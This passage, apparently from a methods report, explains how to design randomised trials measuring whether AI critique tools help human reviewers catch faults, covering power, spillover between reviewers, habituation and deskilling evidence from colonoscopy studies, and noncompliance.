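When each reviewer must work either with or without the tool for the whole trial, a skill test beforehand is often the cheapest way to gain precision. Every reviewer judges the same cases without the tool, and the analysis adjusts for their scores. If test scores correlate at $r$ with results in the trial, the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about $1-r^2$.

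In the example with 40 reviewers and an ICC of 0.1, scores on a test with 20 faulty cases would correlate at about 0.76 with results on the trial's 50 faulty cases, assuming that the tool helps everyone about equally. Adjusting for those scores would reduce the variance by 58%, making 40 reviewers as informative as 96 without a test. The test adds 800 results to the trial's 2,000. Collecting another 2,000 results from the same reviewers during the trial would increase the effective sample by only 8%. The gain from the test is smaller if the tool mostly helps weak reviewers, because test scores then predict the tool group's results less well.

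To stratify, researchers use the same scores before assignment to sort reviewers into bands, such as weak, average and strong, then randomly assign half of each band to the tool. This prevents most of the strong reviewers from landing in one group by chance. Researchers can also pair the most similar reviewers or teams and randomly choose which one in each pair gets the tool. Pairing is especially useful for teams, because if there are only eight, a random draw can easily put the three best in one group. However, if one member of a pair drops out, researchers using the simplest analysis must discard the other too.

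### Randomisation tests

Standard tests rely on approximations that can fail when a trial has only a few reviewers or teams. A randomisation test relies only on the random assignment. Researchers assume that the tool made no difference to anyone, so every team would have had the same result under any assignment. They then compute the difference between groups for every assignment that could have occurred. The p-value is the share of those differences that are at least as large as the one they observed.

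With eight teams, there are 70 ways to choose the four that get the tool. If the actual assignment gives the largest difference, swapping the two groups gives an equally large one in the opposite direction, so the p-value is $2/70$, or 0.029. With four matched pairs, there are only $2^4=16$ assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is $2/16$, or 0.125. A paired trial with eight teams therefore can't give a significant result at the 0.05 level by this test, however well the tool works. At least six pairs are needed for a p-value below 0.05, and at least nine for one below 0.005.

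Researchers must reshuffle access in the same way the trial assigned it. If the trial assigned access by team, reshuffling it by case would bring back the false confidence described above. A small p-value from this test shows only that the tool affected someone, so researchers still need to estimate the average effect.

Imai and colleagues used a randomisation test to check whether giving the judge scores in earlier cases influenced the judge's later decisions. They repeatedly redrew the assignments on every other one of the 274 hearing dates and looked at decisions on the dates in between. They found no sign of influence (p = 0.71), but in their simulations the test reliably detected only large effects, such as one that nearly tripled the odds of a harsher decision.

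### The cost of a stricter threshold

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. For assignment by reviewer, the number of reviewers needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}}\right)^2}{\delta^2}\times\frac{\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}\right]}{m},$$

where $\delta$ is the effect the researchers want to detect, $\alpha$ is the significance threshold and the $z$ terms are points on a standard normal curve. For 80% power, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.842. The other term is 1.960 at a threshold of 0.05 and 2.807 at 0.005, the stricter threshold discussed earlier for new causal claims. The ratio of the sample sizes is

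$$\left(\frac{2.807+0.842}{1.960+0.842}\right)^2\approx1.7.$$

A trial needs about 45 reviewers per group to detect a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 70% at a significance threshold of 0.05, and about 76 at 0.005. These figures assume 50 faulty cases per reviewer and an ICC of 0.1. Adding the 20-case skill test would reduce them to about 19 and 32, so a trial with the test could meet the stricter threshold with fewer reviewers than a trial without it needs for the usual one. All these figures depend on the ICC, which researchers should estimate in a pilot. If it were 0.2, the trial would need nearly twice as many reviewers.

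### Choosing the unit

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of assignment according to how participants can affect one another. A unit that is too small can give a precise estimate of the wrong effect, while one that is larger than necessary uses more reviewers than the trial needs.

| Situation | Assign access by | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| An early test of whether the tool's output helps, with few reviewers and many cases | Case, with every reviewer working both ways | Using the tool on some cases changes how reviewers judge the rest |
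| Audits of whole models, which each auditor can examine only once | Case, with different auditors examining each model with and without the tool | Too few models to generalise from |
| A tool that needs training or changes how people review everything, used by reviewers who work separately | Reviewer, within bands based on a skill test | Too few reviewers to detect a realistic effect |
| Reviewers who share a queue or discuss their cases | Team, in matched pairs if there are at least 12 teams | Teams differ in ways that chance doesn't balance |
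| A tool that researchers can only switch on for everyone at once | Period, with many random switches | Habits from one period carry over into the next |

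## What happens when one reviewer's access affects another's work?

When researchers give a tool to half of a team, the reviewers without it still hear about the faults it finds, draw cases from the same queue and see how quickly its users approve changes. They may then do better or worse than they would if nobody had the tool, so the control group no longer shows how the team would perform without it.

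### How access spills over

Reviewers with a tool can affect the control group's work by sharing tips, even if no one in that group has the tool. Someone with a critique tool may mention that it keeps finding skipped hooks, and colleagues without it start checking for them too. Suppose reviewers find 60% of faults when nobody has the tool and 75% when they have it. If shared tips raise the control group to 66%, the measured gain is 9 points instead of 15. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought this kind of sharing was especially likely in close groups such as classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

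Spillover can hide almost all of a benefit. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, give the example of treatment for parasitic worms. Treated people soon catch worms again from untreated neighbours, so comparing treated and untreated people in the same village shows almost no benefit, even though treating the whole village can work.

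A shared queue can produce the opposite error. Suppose a tool doesn't help anyone find faults. Reviewers find 72% of the faults in easy cases and 48% in hard ones, and half the faulty cases are easy, so the team finds 60%. Half the reviewers then get the tool and start picking cases where its output looks clear, which tend to be easy. Easy cases now make up three-quarters of the faulty cases they review, but only a quarter of those the control group reviews. The tool's users find $0.75\times72+0.25\times48=66\%$ of the faults in their cases, and the control group finds 54%. The measured gain is 12 points, although the team still finds 60% of faults.

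The bias reverses if a manager sends the hard cases to the people with the tool. A tool that speeds up its users could also help the control group, because a shorter queue leaves everyone more time per case.

Norms can bias the result either way. If the tool's users start attaching a failing test to every report, colleagues in the control group may feel obliged to do the same, which would improve their work and make the tool look less useful. If the tool's users approve twice as many changes a day, those colleagues may rush to keep up and miss more faults, which would make the tool look more useful.

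Reviewers in the control group may also resent going without the tool and put in less effort, which exaggerates its benefit. Or they may work harder to prove they don't need it, which understates its benefit.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, separated the effects that such a comparison mixes together. In their notation, $\bar Y(z;\psi)$ is the average outcome, here the detection rate, for people whose own access is $z$ (1 with the tool, 0 without) when researchers assign access by the rule $\psi$. The average for everyone under that rule is $\bar Y(\psi)$. If $\psi$ gives the tool to half of each team and $\phi$ gives it to nobody, the four effects are

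$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \bar Y(1;\psi)-\bar Y(0;\psi)\\
\text{spillover} &= \bar Y(0;\psi)-\bar Y(0;\phi)\\
\text{total} &= \bar Y(1;\psi)-\bar Y(0;\phi)\\
\text{overall} &= \bar Y(\psi)-\bar Y(\phi).
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the sum of the direct and spillover effects. For the two invented trials, the figures are:

| | Shared tips | Tool users take easier cases |
|---|---|---|
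| Nobody has the tool | 60% | 60% |
| Half have it: reviewers with the tool | 75% | 66% |
| Half have it: reviewers without the tool | 66% | 54% |
| Direct effect | +9 | +12 |
| Spillover effect | +6 | −6 |
| Total effect | +15 | +6 |
| Overall effect | +10.5 | 0 |

A trial that assigns access by reviewer within teams estimates the direct effect. An organisation deciding whether to buy the tool for everyone needs the full-access effect, and none of the four effects at half access is sure to equal it. With shared tips, the full-access effect is 15 points, provided that tips don't help people who already have the tool. When tool users take the easier cases, the total effect at half access is 6 points but the full-access effect is zero, because once everyone has the tool, nobody can leave the hard cases to colleagues without it.

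The trial's error is the direct effect minus the full-access effect, which can be written as

$$\left[\bar Y(1;\psi)-\bar Y(1;\text{all})\right]-\left[\bar Y(0;\psi)-\bar Y(0;\phi)\right],$$

where "all" means that everyone has the tool. The first bracket is the advantage that the tool's users get from having colleagues without it, and the second is the spillover effect on those colleagues. The error is $0-6=-6$ points with shared tips and $6-(-6)=12$ points when tool users take the easier cases.

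These definitions assume that spillover stays within teams, which statisticians call partial interference. In a trial with 20 teams of six, this cuts the number of potential detection rates for each reviewer from $2^{120}$ to 64, one for each way to assign access within her own team. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) also assumes that her detection rate depends on how many teammates have access but not on which ones, which leaves 12 potential rates. Researchers can estimate the effects without this second assumption, but they need it or something similar to calculate valid margins of error. The second assumption is doubtful if everyone on a team takes advice from one senior reviewer.

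The partial interference assumption fails if teams share a chat channel or lend each other reviewers. As a partial check, researchers can compare two groups of teams without access, those that work closely with teams with access and those that don't, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Assigning access in two stages

Researchers can estimate all of these effects by randomising twice. They first randomly assign each team a share of access, such as none, half or all. In the teams assigned half, they then randomly choose which reviewers get the tool. Different comparisons give different effects:

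| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Direct, at half access | Reviewers with and without the tool in half-access teams |
| Spillover on reviewers without the tool | Reviewers without it in half-access teams, and reviewers in no-access teams |
| Spillover on reviewers with the tool | Reviewers in full-access teams, and reviewers with it in half-access teams |
| Total, at half access | Reviewers with it in half-access teams, and reviewers in no-access teams |
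| Overall, at half access | Everyone in half-access teams, and everyone in no-access teams |
| Full-access | Everyone in full-access teams, and everyone in no-access teams |

To measure how a tool changes outcomes compared with no access, a trial needs some teams in which no reviewer has it. Jiang and colleagues analysed a trial of health insurance in 436 Indian villages, where researchers offered free enrolment to 90%, 70% or 50% of participating households in each village. Researchers can use this design to estimate how outcomes change as the share rises from 50% to 90%, but not how they differ from outcomes in a village with no offers.

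The share of a team that has the tool should be calculated over the whole team, including people outside the trial. If half of a team volunteers and half of the volunteers get the tool, only a quarter of the team has it.

### Displacement in the French job market

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used two-stage assignment to test whether helping some people find work harms others who want the same jobs. The trial offered intensive job-placement help to young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. The researchers first randomly set the share of eligible people to be offered help in each market at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose which people would get the offer.

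Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) presented preliminary results in slides with the same title. The outcome was whether unemployed participants had a durable job contract after six months. The effects are in percentage points, averaged over the different shares, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +5.1 (1.5) | +1.6 (1.2) |
| Spillover effect | −3.9 (1.6) | +0.8 (1.5) |
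| Total effect | +1.2 (1.3) | +2.4 (1.3) |

Comparing men with the offer only to men without it in the same area would have shown a gain of 5.1 points. But about three-quarters of that gap arose because men without the offer did worse than men in areas where nobody had it. These estimates imply that making the offer to half the men in an area would have lowered the share of all eligible men with a durable contract by about 1.4 points, although that fall could be due to chance.

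The evidence of displacement is weaker than the men's figures suggest. The researchers were surprised to find no displacement among women, and the more subgroups they examined, the more likely one was to show an effect by chance. For men and women together, the estimated displacement was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1. But according to the abstract of Crépon and colleagues' 2012 working paper, the gains at eight months also appeared to come partly at other job seekers' expense, particularly where jobs were scarce. The gains were temporary, and the programme had very little net benefit.

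Easy cases in a shared queue are like jobs in a weak labour market, because when one reviewer takes a case, another can't. But a good oversight tool can increase the total number of faults found, so the comparison is imperfect. The French trial may also have missed some displacement, because participants could have taken jobs from people who weren't eligible. In an oversight trial, the hard cases might similarly end up with a senior reviewer whose work the trial doesn't measure.

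### How many teams two-stage assignment needs

Baird and colleagues derived the precision of these designs. With $C$ teams of $n$ reviewers, a share $f$ of the teams having partial access and a share $g$ having none, the variance of the estimated total effect is

$$\frac{s^2}{nC}\left[n\rho\left(\frac1f+\frac1g\right)+(1-\rho)\left(\frac{1}{pf}+\frac1g\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores, $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates' scores and $p$ is the share of reviewers with the tool in partial-access teams. For the spillover effect on reviewers without the tool, $1-p$ replaces $p$. When teammates' scores are strongly correlated, the first term dominates, and adding reviewers to each team helps much less than adding teams.

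Suppose that teams have six reviewers, scores have a standard deviation of 17 points and teammates' scores have a correlation of 0.2. A third of the teams get no access, a third get half and a third get full access. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect in the shared-tips example at a threshold of 0.05, a trial would need roughly:

| Effect | Size (points) | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full-access | 15 | 21 |
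| Total, at half access | 15 | 27 |
| Overall, at half access | 10.5 | 42 |
| Direct, at half access | 9 | 45 |
| Spillover on reviewers without the tool | 6 | 153 |

The smaller figures are slightly too low because the formula is less reliable with few teams. A skill test beforehand would reduce all the figures. Even so, few organisations have 153 review teams, so most trials can't measure a spillover of 6 points.

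Simpler designs need fewer teams. If researchers only want to measure the effect of full access, they can give the tool to everyone in some teams and no one in the others, which would take about 14 teams instead of 21. If they mainly want to measure spillover, they can drop the full-access teams, give no one access in about 46% of teams, and give half the members access in the rest. That would take about 100 teams instead of 153. Using more than one level of partial access shows how spillover changes as access spreads, but reduces precision. In one of Baird and colleagues' examples, moving from a design with no access and half access to the five shares used in France raised the standard error of the average total effect by 16%, which would take about a third more groups to offset.

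The cost may help explain why two-stage trials are uncommon. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes them as rarely conducted or justified. Raji and Liu noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet widely applied them to decisions people make with algorithms.

### Cheaper ways to limit spillover

Assigning the tool to whole teams is the simplest way to estimate the effect of giving everyone access, although teams without the tool may still resent or copy those that have it. This design can't measure spillover, and it needs more reviewers than assigning the tool to individuals.

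If there are too few teams to randomise by team, researchers can randomly split a team's incoming cases into two queues, one for reviewers with the tool and one for those without. Reviewers can still choose cases within their own queue, but the tool's users can't leave the hard ones to the control group. Separate queues don't stop reviewers from sharing tips or copying each other's habits.

Another option is to keep one queue, assign each case at random by computer, and forbid swaps. In the example with easy and hard cases, both groups would then get the same mix and score about 60%, so the trial would correctly report no effect. Researchers should also give everyone the same number of cases, or faster reviewers will reduce the load on slower ones. But random assignment changes the job if reviewers normally pass cases to whoever knows the code best, and the tool might have helped them do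 that.

Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested limiting the sharing of tips by keeping the groups physically apart, either by scheduling them at different times or by recruiting people from different places. But the more a trial separates people who normally work together, the less it shows about ordinary work. Promising the control group the tool after the trial may reduce resentment.

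Researchers can also record who talks to whom and use the records to estimate spillover. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) does this for a social network in which people's contacts may influence them. Among reviewers without the tool, researchers can compare those who have a contact with access to it and those who don't. A simple comparison would be biased, because reviewers with more contacts are more likely to know someone with the tool. If each person has an independent 50% chance of access, the chance that none of a reviewer's contacts has the tool is 50% for a reviewer with one contact and about 6% for a reviewer with four. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each reviewer's result by the inverse of the probability that the reviewer would end up in their group.

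Researchers should record whom reviewers consult before assigning access, since the tool may change whom they ask for help. These records can also show whether the official teams are the right groups to use for assignment. If reviewers mostly consult people in other teams, their circles of contacts overlap. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* warns that two-stage assignment may be infeasible in that case.

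### With only three or four teams

Three or four teams are too few to estimate the full-access effect by comparing teams. Under the assumptions used above, the difference between two teams of six would have a standard deviation of about 14 points even if the tool did nothing, so a real effect of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With four teams, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the tool, so a randomisation test can't give a p-value below 0.33.

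Researchers can still randomly assign reviewers within each team and test whether the tool affects anyone. Spillover doesn't invalidate this test, because if the tool affected nobody, there would be nothing to spill over. But a significant result doesn't prove that the tool improves oversight, since the tool's users may have taken the easier cases. With four teams of ten, the standard error of the direct effect would be about 5 points, so researchers would probably miss a modest effect unless they also used a skill test.

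The direct effect is sometimes a minimum for the full-access effect. If a computer allocates the cases and the control group hasn't lost motivation or started to rush, the main remaining spillover is probably shared tips. These help the control group, which narrows the gap between the groups. A direct effect of 9 points therefore suggests a full-access effect of at least 9, as long as the tool's users would do no worse when all their colleagues had it too. This estimate still has a margin of error and applies only to the teams studied.

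Researchers can check these conditions by logging swaps, comparing the difficulty of the two groups' cases and asking the control group what they learned from colleagues. They can also check whether the control group improved mainly on the kinds of fault the tool finds, which would suggest that tips had spread. To estimate the full-access effect, they would need more teams. They could perhaps run the same trial in several organisations and randomly assign whole teams within each one.

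## How do effects change as reviewers get used to the tool?

Access to a tool can change a reviewer's own later work as well as her colleagues'. After a month of critiques, she may read code less closely, dismiss critiques because so many were false alarms, or know which mistakes the agent tends to make. These carryover effects can influence her decisions whether or not she has the tool for a given case.

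This makes it risky to switch the tool on and off between one reviewer's cases. By the middle of such a trial, the reviewer is partly used to the tool and may work worse without it than she did before the trial.

### How past use changes a reviewer's response

Raji and Liu model judges who get an algorithm's advice on some of their cases. When the advice differs from what a judge would usually decide, the judge follows it with a probability that depends on past cases. They propose three models of how. In the exposure model, judges follow advice more often if they have had it on more of their past cases, because they like to handle cases consistently. In the capacity model, judges follow advice less often as they see more alarms, because they can act on only so many. In the trust model, judges follow advice less often as they see the algorithm make more errors.

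In the simplest version, the probability that the judge follows the advice is $b+ax$ in the exposure model and $b-ax$ in the other two. Here $b$ is the starting probability, $a$ is the strength of the habit, and $x$ is the share of past cases on which the judge had advice, saw an alarm or saw an error, depending on the model.

The same models can describe a reviewer with an oversight tool. Suppose that following the tool every time would raise the share of cases she reports by 20 percentage points, that $b=0.5$ and $a=0.4$, and that the tool raises an alarm on half of all cases and is wrong on a quarter. Two ways of assigning access would then give different results:

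| Model | Measured rise in reports if every reviewer has the tool on half her cases | Measured rise if half the reviewers have it on every case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 14 points | 18 points |
| Capacity | 8 points | 6 points |
| Trust | 9 points | 8 points |

The right-hand column shows the full-access effect. Assignment by case understates it in the exposure model and overstates it in the other two, so researchers who don't know which model fits their reviewers can't tell whether their estimate is too low or too high. The trust model also applies only if reviewers learn quickly whether the tool was right, which they often don't. All three models assume that people return to their usual judgement whenever the tool is absent, so none covers a gain or loss of skill.

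Raji and Liu used data from the Dane County bail trial to illustrate how large the error could be. They divided the real cases among two or three simulated judges who behaved as the models predict. In one comparison, they either split the cases with scores equally between two judges or gave them all to one. The estimated effect on bail decisions changed by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The estimated effect on whether decisions turned out to be correct barely changed.

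These results can't show whether real judges follow the models, because the simulated judges were required to. The simulation also assumes that the real judge would have made the same decisions without advice, even when the judge saw the scores. A tenfold change can be small in absolute terms if the original effect was close to zero. The paper's main text says that more frequent alarms lowered the estimated effect, but an appendix says that they raised it.

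The real data contain a hint of carryover, though Raji and Liu call it far from conclusive. On days when a larger share of cases had scores, the judge agreed with the algorithm more often in cases with scores (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without them (−0.18). This pattern raises doubts about Imai and colleagues' earlier test for carryover. Every reshuffle in that test gave the judge scores on about half the cases, so Raji and Liu argue that the test couldn't detect a habit that depends on that share.

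### Immediate, habituation, global and skilling effects

Wang and Baiocchi separate what a tool does on first use from what it does once people are used to it. Let $\bar Y_t(h,z)$ be the average outcome on case number $t$. The history $h$ is 1 if reviewers had the tool on every earlier case and 0 if they never had it, and $z$ is 1 if they have it on this case and 0 if they don't. The four effects are

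$$\begin{aligned}
\text{immediate} &= \bar Y_t(0,1)-\bar Y_t(0,0)\\
\text{habituation} &= \bar Y_t(1,1)-\bar Y_t(0,1)\\
\text{global} &= \bar Y_t(1,1)-\bar Y_t(0,0)\\
\text{skilling} &= \bar Y_t(1,0)-\bar Y_t(0,0).
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect, which is the full-access effect on case $t$, equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A negative skilling effect means that reviewers who lose the tool do worse than if they had never had it.

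In this invented example, the outcome is the share of faults that reviewers find:

| | Without the tool on this case | With the tool on this case |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool before | 60% | 68% |
| Had it on every earlier case | 56% | 63% |

The tool adds 8 points on first use, but habituation reduces that gain by 5, so the global effect of having the tool all along, compared with never having it, is 3 points. When reviewers who are used to the tool lose it, they drop 7 points, from 3 above those who never had it to 4 below.

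A trial that switched the tool on for a random half of each reviewer's cases would overstate its value. If habits formed at half strength, reviewers would find 65.5% of faults with the tool and 58% without it. The measured gain would be 7.5 points, more than twice the global effect.

Other habits would cause the opposite error, making a trial understate the tool's benefit. Suppose regular use makes reviewers 20 points more likely to follow a tool that is right 80% of the time. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, this raises accuracy by 12 points when reviewers always have the tool, but a trial that gives it to them on half their cases would eventually measure only half of that gain. Such a trial also understates the benefit if reviewers gradually learn when to trust the tool, and overstates it if they grow tired of false alarms. The 12-point figure depends on the unrealistic assumption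 that reviewers working alone would agree with the tool equally often whether it is right or wrong.

Knowing the immediate and habituation effects separately can help an organisation decide what to do. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, reviewers should practise on old cases before they use it on new ones, or the designers should make it easier to learn. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, refresher training or showing the tool only on the cases where it helps most might work. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing reviewers, because whether the benefit faded through too much trust in the tool or through inattention to it can't be determined from the figures alone.

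A tool's benefit can also shrink without habituation, as people get better at the job. Something similar happened with DeepMind's raters, when practice seemed to remove the advantage of seeing evidence. Suppose that, for this reason, first-time users gain 10 points in week 1 but only 8 in week 12. If habituation takes away another 5 points, the global effect falls from 10 points to 3, but only 5 of the 7 points lost come from repeated use of the tool.

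Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, some people used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after its removal. The median trial had 89 people making 28 decisions each, which is probably too few decisions to show habits that take weeks to form. An AI tool found the papers, screened them and extracted the data, which one of the researchers then checked. She corrected the tool's answer on repeated use for 36 trials, so the count depends heavily on her judgement.

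### Do people lose skill when they use AI?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on their screen, much as a risk flag marks a line of code.

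The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did 648 examinations without AI and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of them. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

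On the days with AI, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 examinations. Comparing days with and without AI would therefore suggest that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Detection with AI was no better than it had been before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials, which averaged 8.1 points in one meta-analysis, may come from worse performance without AI rather than better performance with it.

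This was an observational study that didn't include centres that never had AI for comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. Detection rates tended to fall furthest at the centres where they were highest at the start, as they would if those rates had been high partly by luck. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the men's fall could be due to chance. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

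A later study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was whether the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
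|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

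Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. The studies also used different AI systems and outcomes. Neither had a group that never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from changes that would have happened anyway. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline, has the same problem. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may simply have gained experience over that time.

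### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that staggers both the introduction and the withdrawal of the tool. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups get the tool at different times and keep it. The double wedge adds groups that start with the tool and lose it at different times, along with groups that always or never have it. With four periods, it looks like this:

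| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in period 2 | – | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | Tool |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | – | – | – |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | – | – |
| Stops in period 4 | Tool | Tool | Tool | – |

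In period 3, reviewers who will stop in period 4 have so far had the same access as those who always have the tool, so researchers can pool the two groups. They can likewise pool reviewers who will start in period 4 with those who never have it. The comparisons for period 3 are then:

| Effect | Comparison in period 3 |
|---|---|
| Global | "Always" and "stops in 4", against "never" and "starts in 4" |
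| Immediate | "Starts in 3", against "never" and "starts in 4" |
| Habituation | "Always" and "stops in 4", against "starts in 3" |
| Skilling | "Stops in 3", against "never" and "starts in 4" |

Wang and Baiocchi define a period as a single decision. If each period is instead a week, the immediate effect becomes the effect of the first week's use, including any habits that form during that week.

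The design needs many reviewers, because each comparison uses only some of them. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects. Under their formula, a trial with 40 reviewers and four periods would have about seven in the "never" group, six in the "always" group, 16 in the groups that start later and 11 in those that stop. If reviewers' detection rates have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, the estimate of the global effect in period 4 has a standard error of about 9.5 points. The standard error would be 5.4 points in a trial that gave 20 reviewers the tool throughout and the other 20 no access.

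The estimate of lost skill is even weaker. In period 4, it compares about four reviewers who have just lost the tool with seven who never had it. The trial would need more than 2,000 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented example's 4-point loss from that period alone. Pooling periods and giving everyone a skill test beforehand would reduce that number, but few organisations could run such a trial.

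Assigning access by case gives a biased estimate of the global effect, but in a small trial it can still be more accurate than the double wedge. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing deference to the tool, the double wedge needed at least 175 people to have the smaller typical error when the habit of deferring was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. But researchers can't estimate the other three effects from a trial that assigns access by case without strong assumptions about how habits form.

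The double wedge also assumes that reviewers don't affect one another and that their decisions don't depend on what will happen later. If reviewers do affect one another, researchers will have to assign whole teams to the schedules. A reviewer who knows that she will lose the tool next week might start practising without it, so researchers should keep the schedule hidden from reviewers.

The framework also assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation for each case and stays fixed throughout the trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models break these assumptions, because a model's answers depend on what each user asks and the model may adapt to the user's preferences. After three periods, a reviewer in the "always" group might have a critique tool that has adapted to her coding style, while a reviewer who has just started has a new copy. Comparing the two reviewers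 would then mix the effects of habit with those of the tool's adaptation. Switching off the tool's memory and fixing its version would help, but reviewers who get better at asking questions would still get better answers.

### Crossovers, washouts and long parallel trials

In a crossover trial, each reviewer works for one block of time with the tool and another without it, in random order. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 65 of the 189 trials that assigned access by decision-maker used this design. It needs relatively few reviewers because it compares each reviewer's results with and without the tool, but the first block can affect results in the second.

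Suppose habits in the invented example form quickly, so that reviewers find 63% of faults over a whole block with the tool. Those who start without it find 60% in their first block, and those who have just lost it find 56% in their second. The average without the tool is 58%, so the trial shows a gain of 5 points instead of the true 3. Using only the first block would give the right answer on average, but it would compare different reviewers, which loses the main advantage of a crossover. Testing for carryover before deciding whether to use the second block doesn't solve the problem, because that test also compares different reviewers and will often miss carryover that matters.

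A washout is a gap between the blocks that gives habits time to fade. In a drug trial, researchers can set its length from how quickly the body clears the drug, but nobody knows how quickly a reviewer regains the habit of reading every line. If the 4-point loss halved each week, 1 point would remain after two weeks and a quarter of a point after four. Reviewers should spend the gap reviewing without the tool, since time off may not restore a skill they have stopped practising. The Norwegian results are some evidence that a washout can restore lost skill, but it won't erase lasting knowledge, such as a reviewer's discovery that an agent often skips hooks.

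Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to see whether their finding holds elsewhere. Such trials should measure the carryover by comparing doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who haven't yet had it, in the same weeks and with no washout between blocks.

In a parallel trial, each reviewer has the tool throughout or never has it, which avoids carryover between the two conditions. This was the most common design in the review, with 124 trials. The main risk is stopping too early. Suppose the 5-point habituation effect takes three weeks to reach half its size. A three-week trial would then show an average gain of about 6.6 points, although the long-run gain is only 3. Researchers should therefore plot the gain week by week and, if possible, continue the trial until the gain levels off.

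A parallel trial can't show how much of the final effect is due to habituation, or whether reviewers have lost skill, but a small addition can. For the last week, researchers could take the tool away from a random half of the reviewers who have it and give it to a random half of those who don't. With 40 reviewers, that would make four groups of ten, one for each cell of the table (60%, 68%, 56% and 63%). Until then, all 40 would contribute to the estimate of the global effect. Each of the four effects in the last week would have a standard error of about 7.6 points, which is smaller than the double wedge's in its final period but still too large to detect a 4-point loss of skill.

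## What if reviewers ignore the tool, use a substitute or drop out?

Researchers can assign access to a tool, but they can't make reviewers use it or do without it. Some reviewers who get a critique tool never open it. Some in the control group paste the code they are reviewing into a chatbot, and some reviewers leave before the trial ends. Trying to correct for this by comparing reviewers according to what they did, rather than what they were assigned, often makes the estimate worse.

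### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Suppose 70% of the tool group use the tool, and 10% of the control group use an equivalent. In this invented example, both groups contain the same mix of three kinds of reviewer:

| Reviewers who | Share of each group | Faults found in the tool group | Faults found in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use such a tool only if offered it | 60% | 65% | 55% |
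| Use one either way | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Use none either way | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| All reviewers | 100% | 65% | 59% |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whatever they went on to do. Here it is 65% minus 59%, or 6 points.

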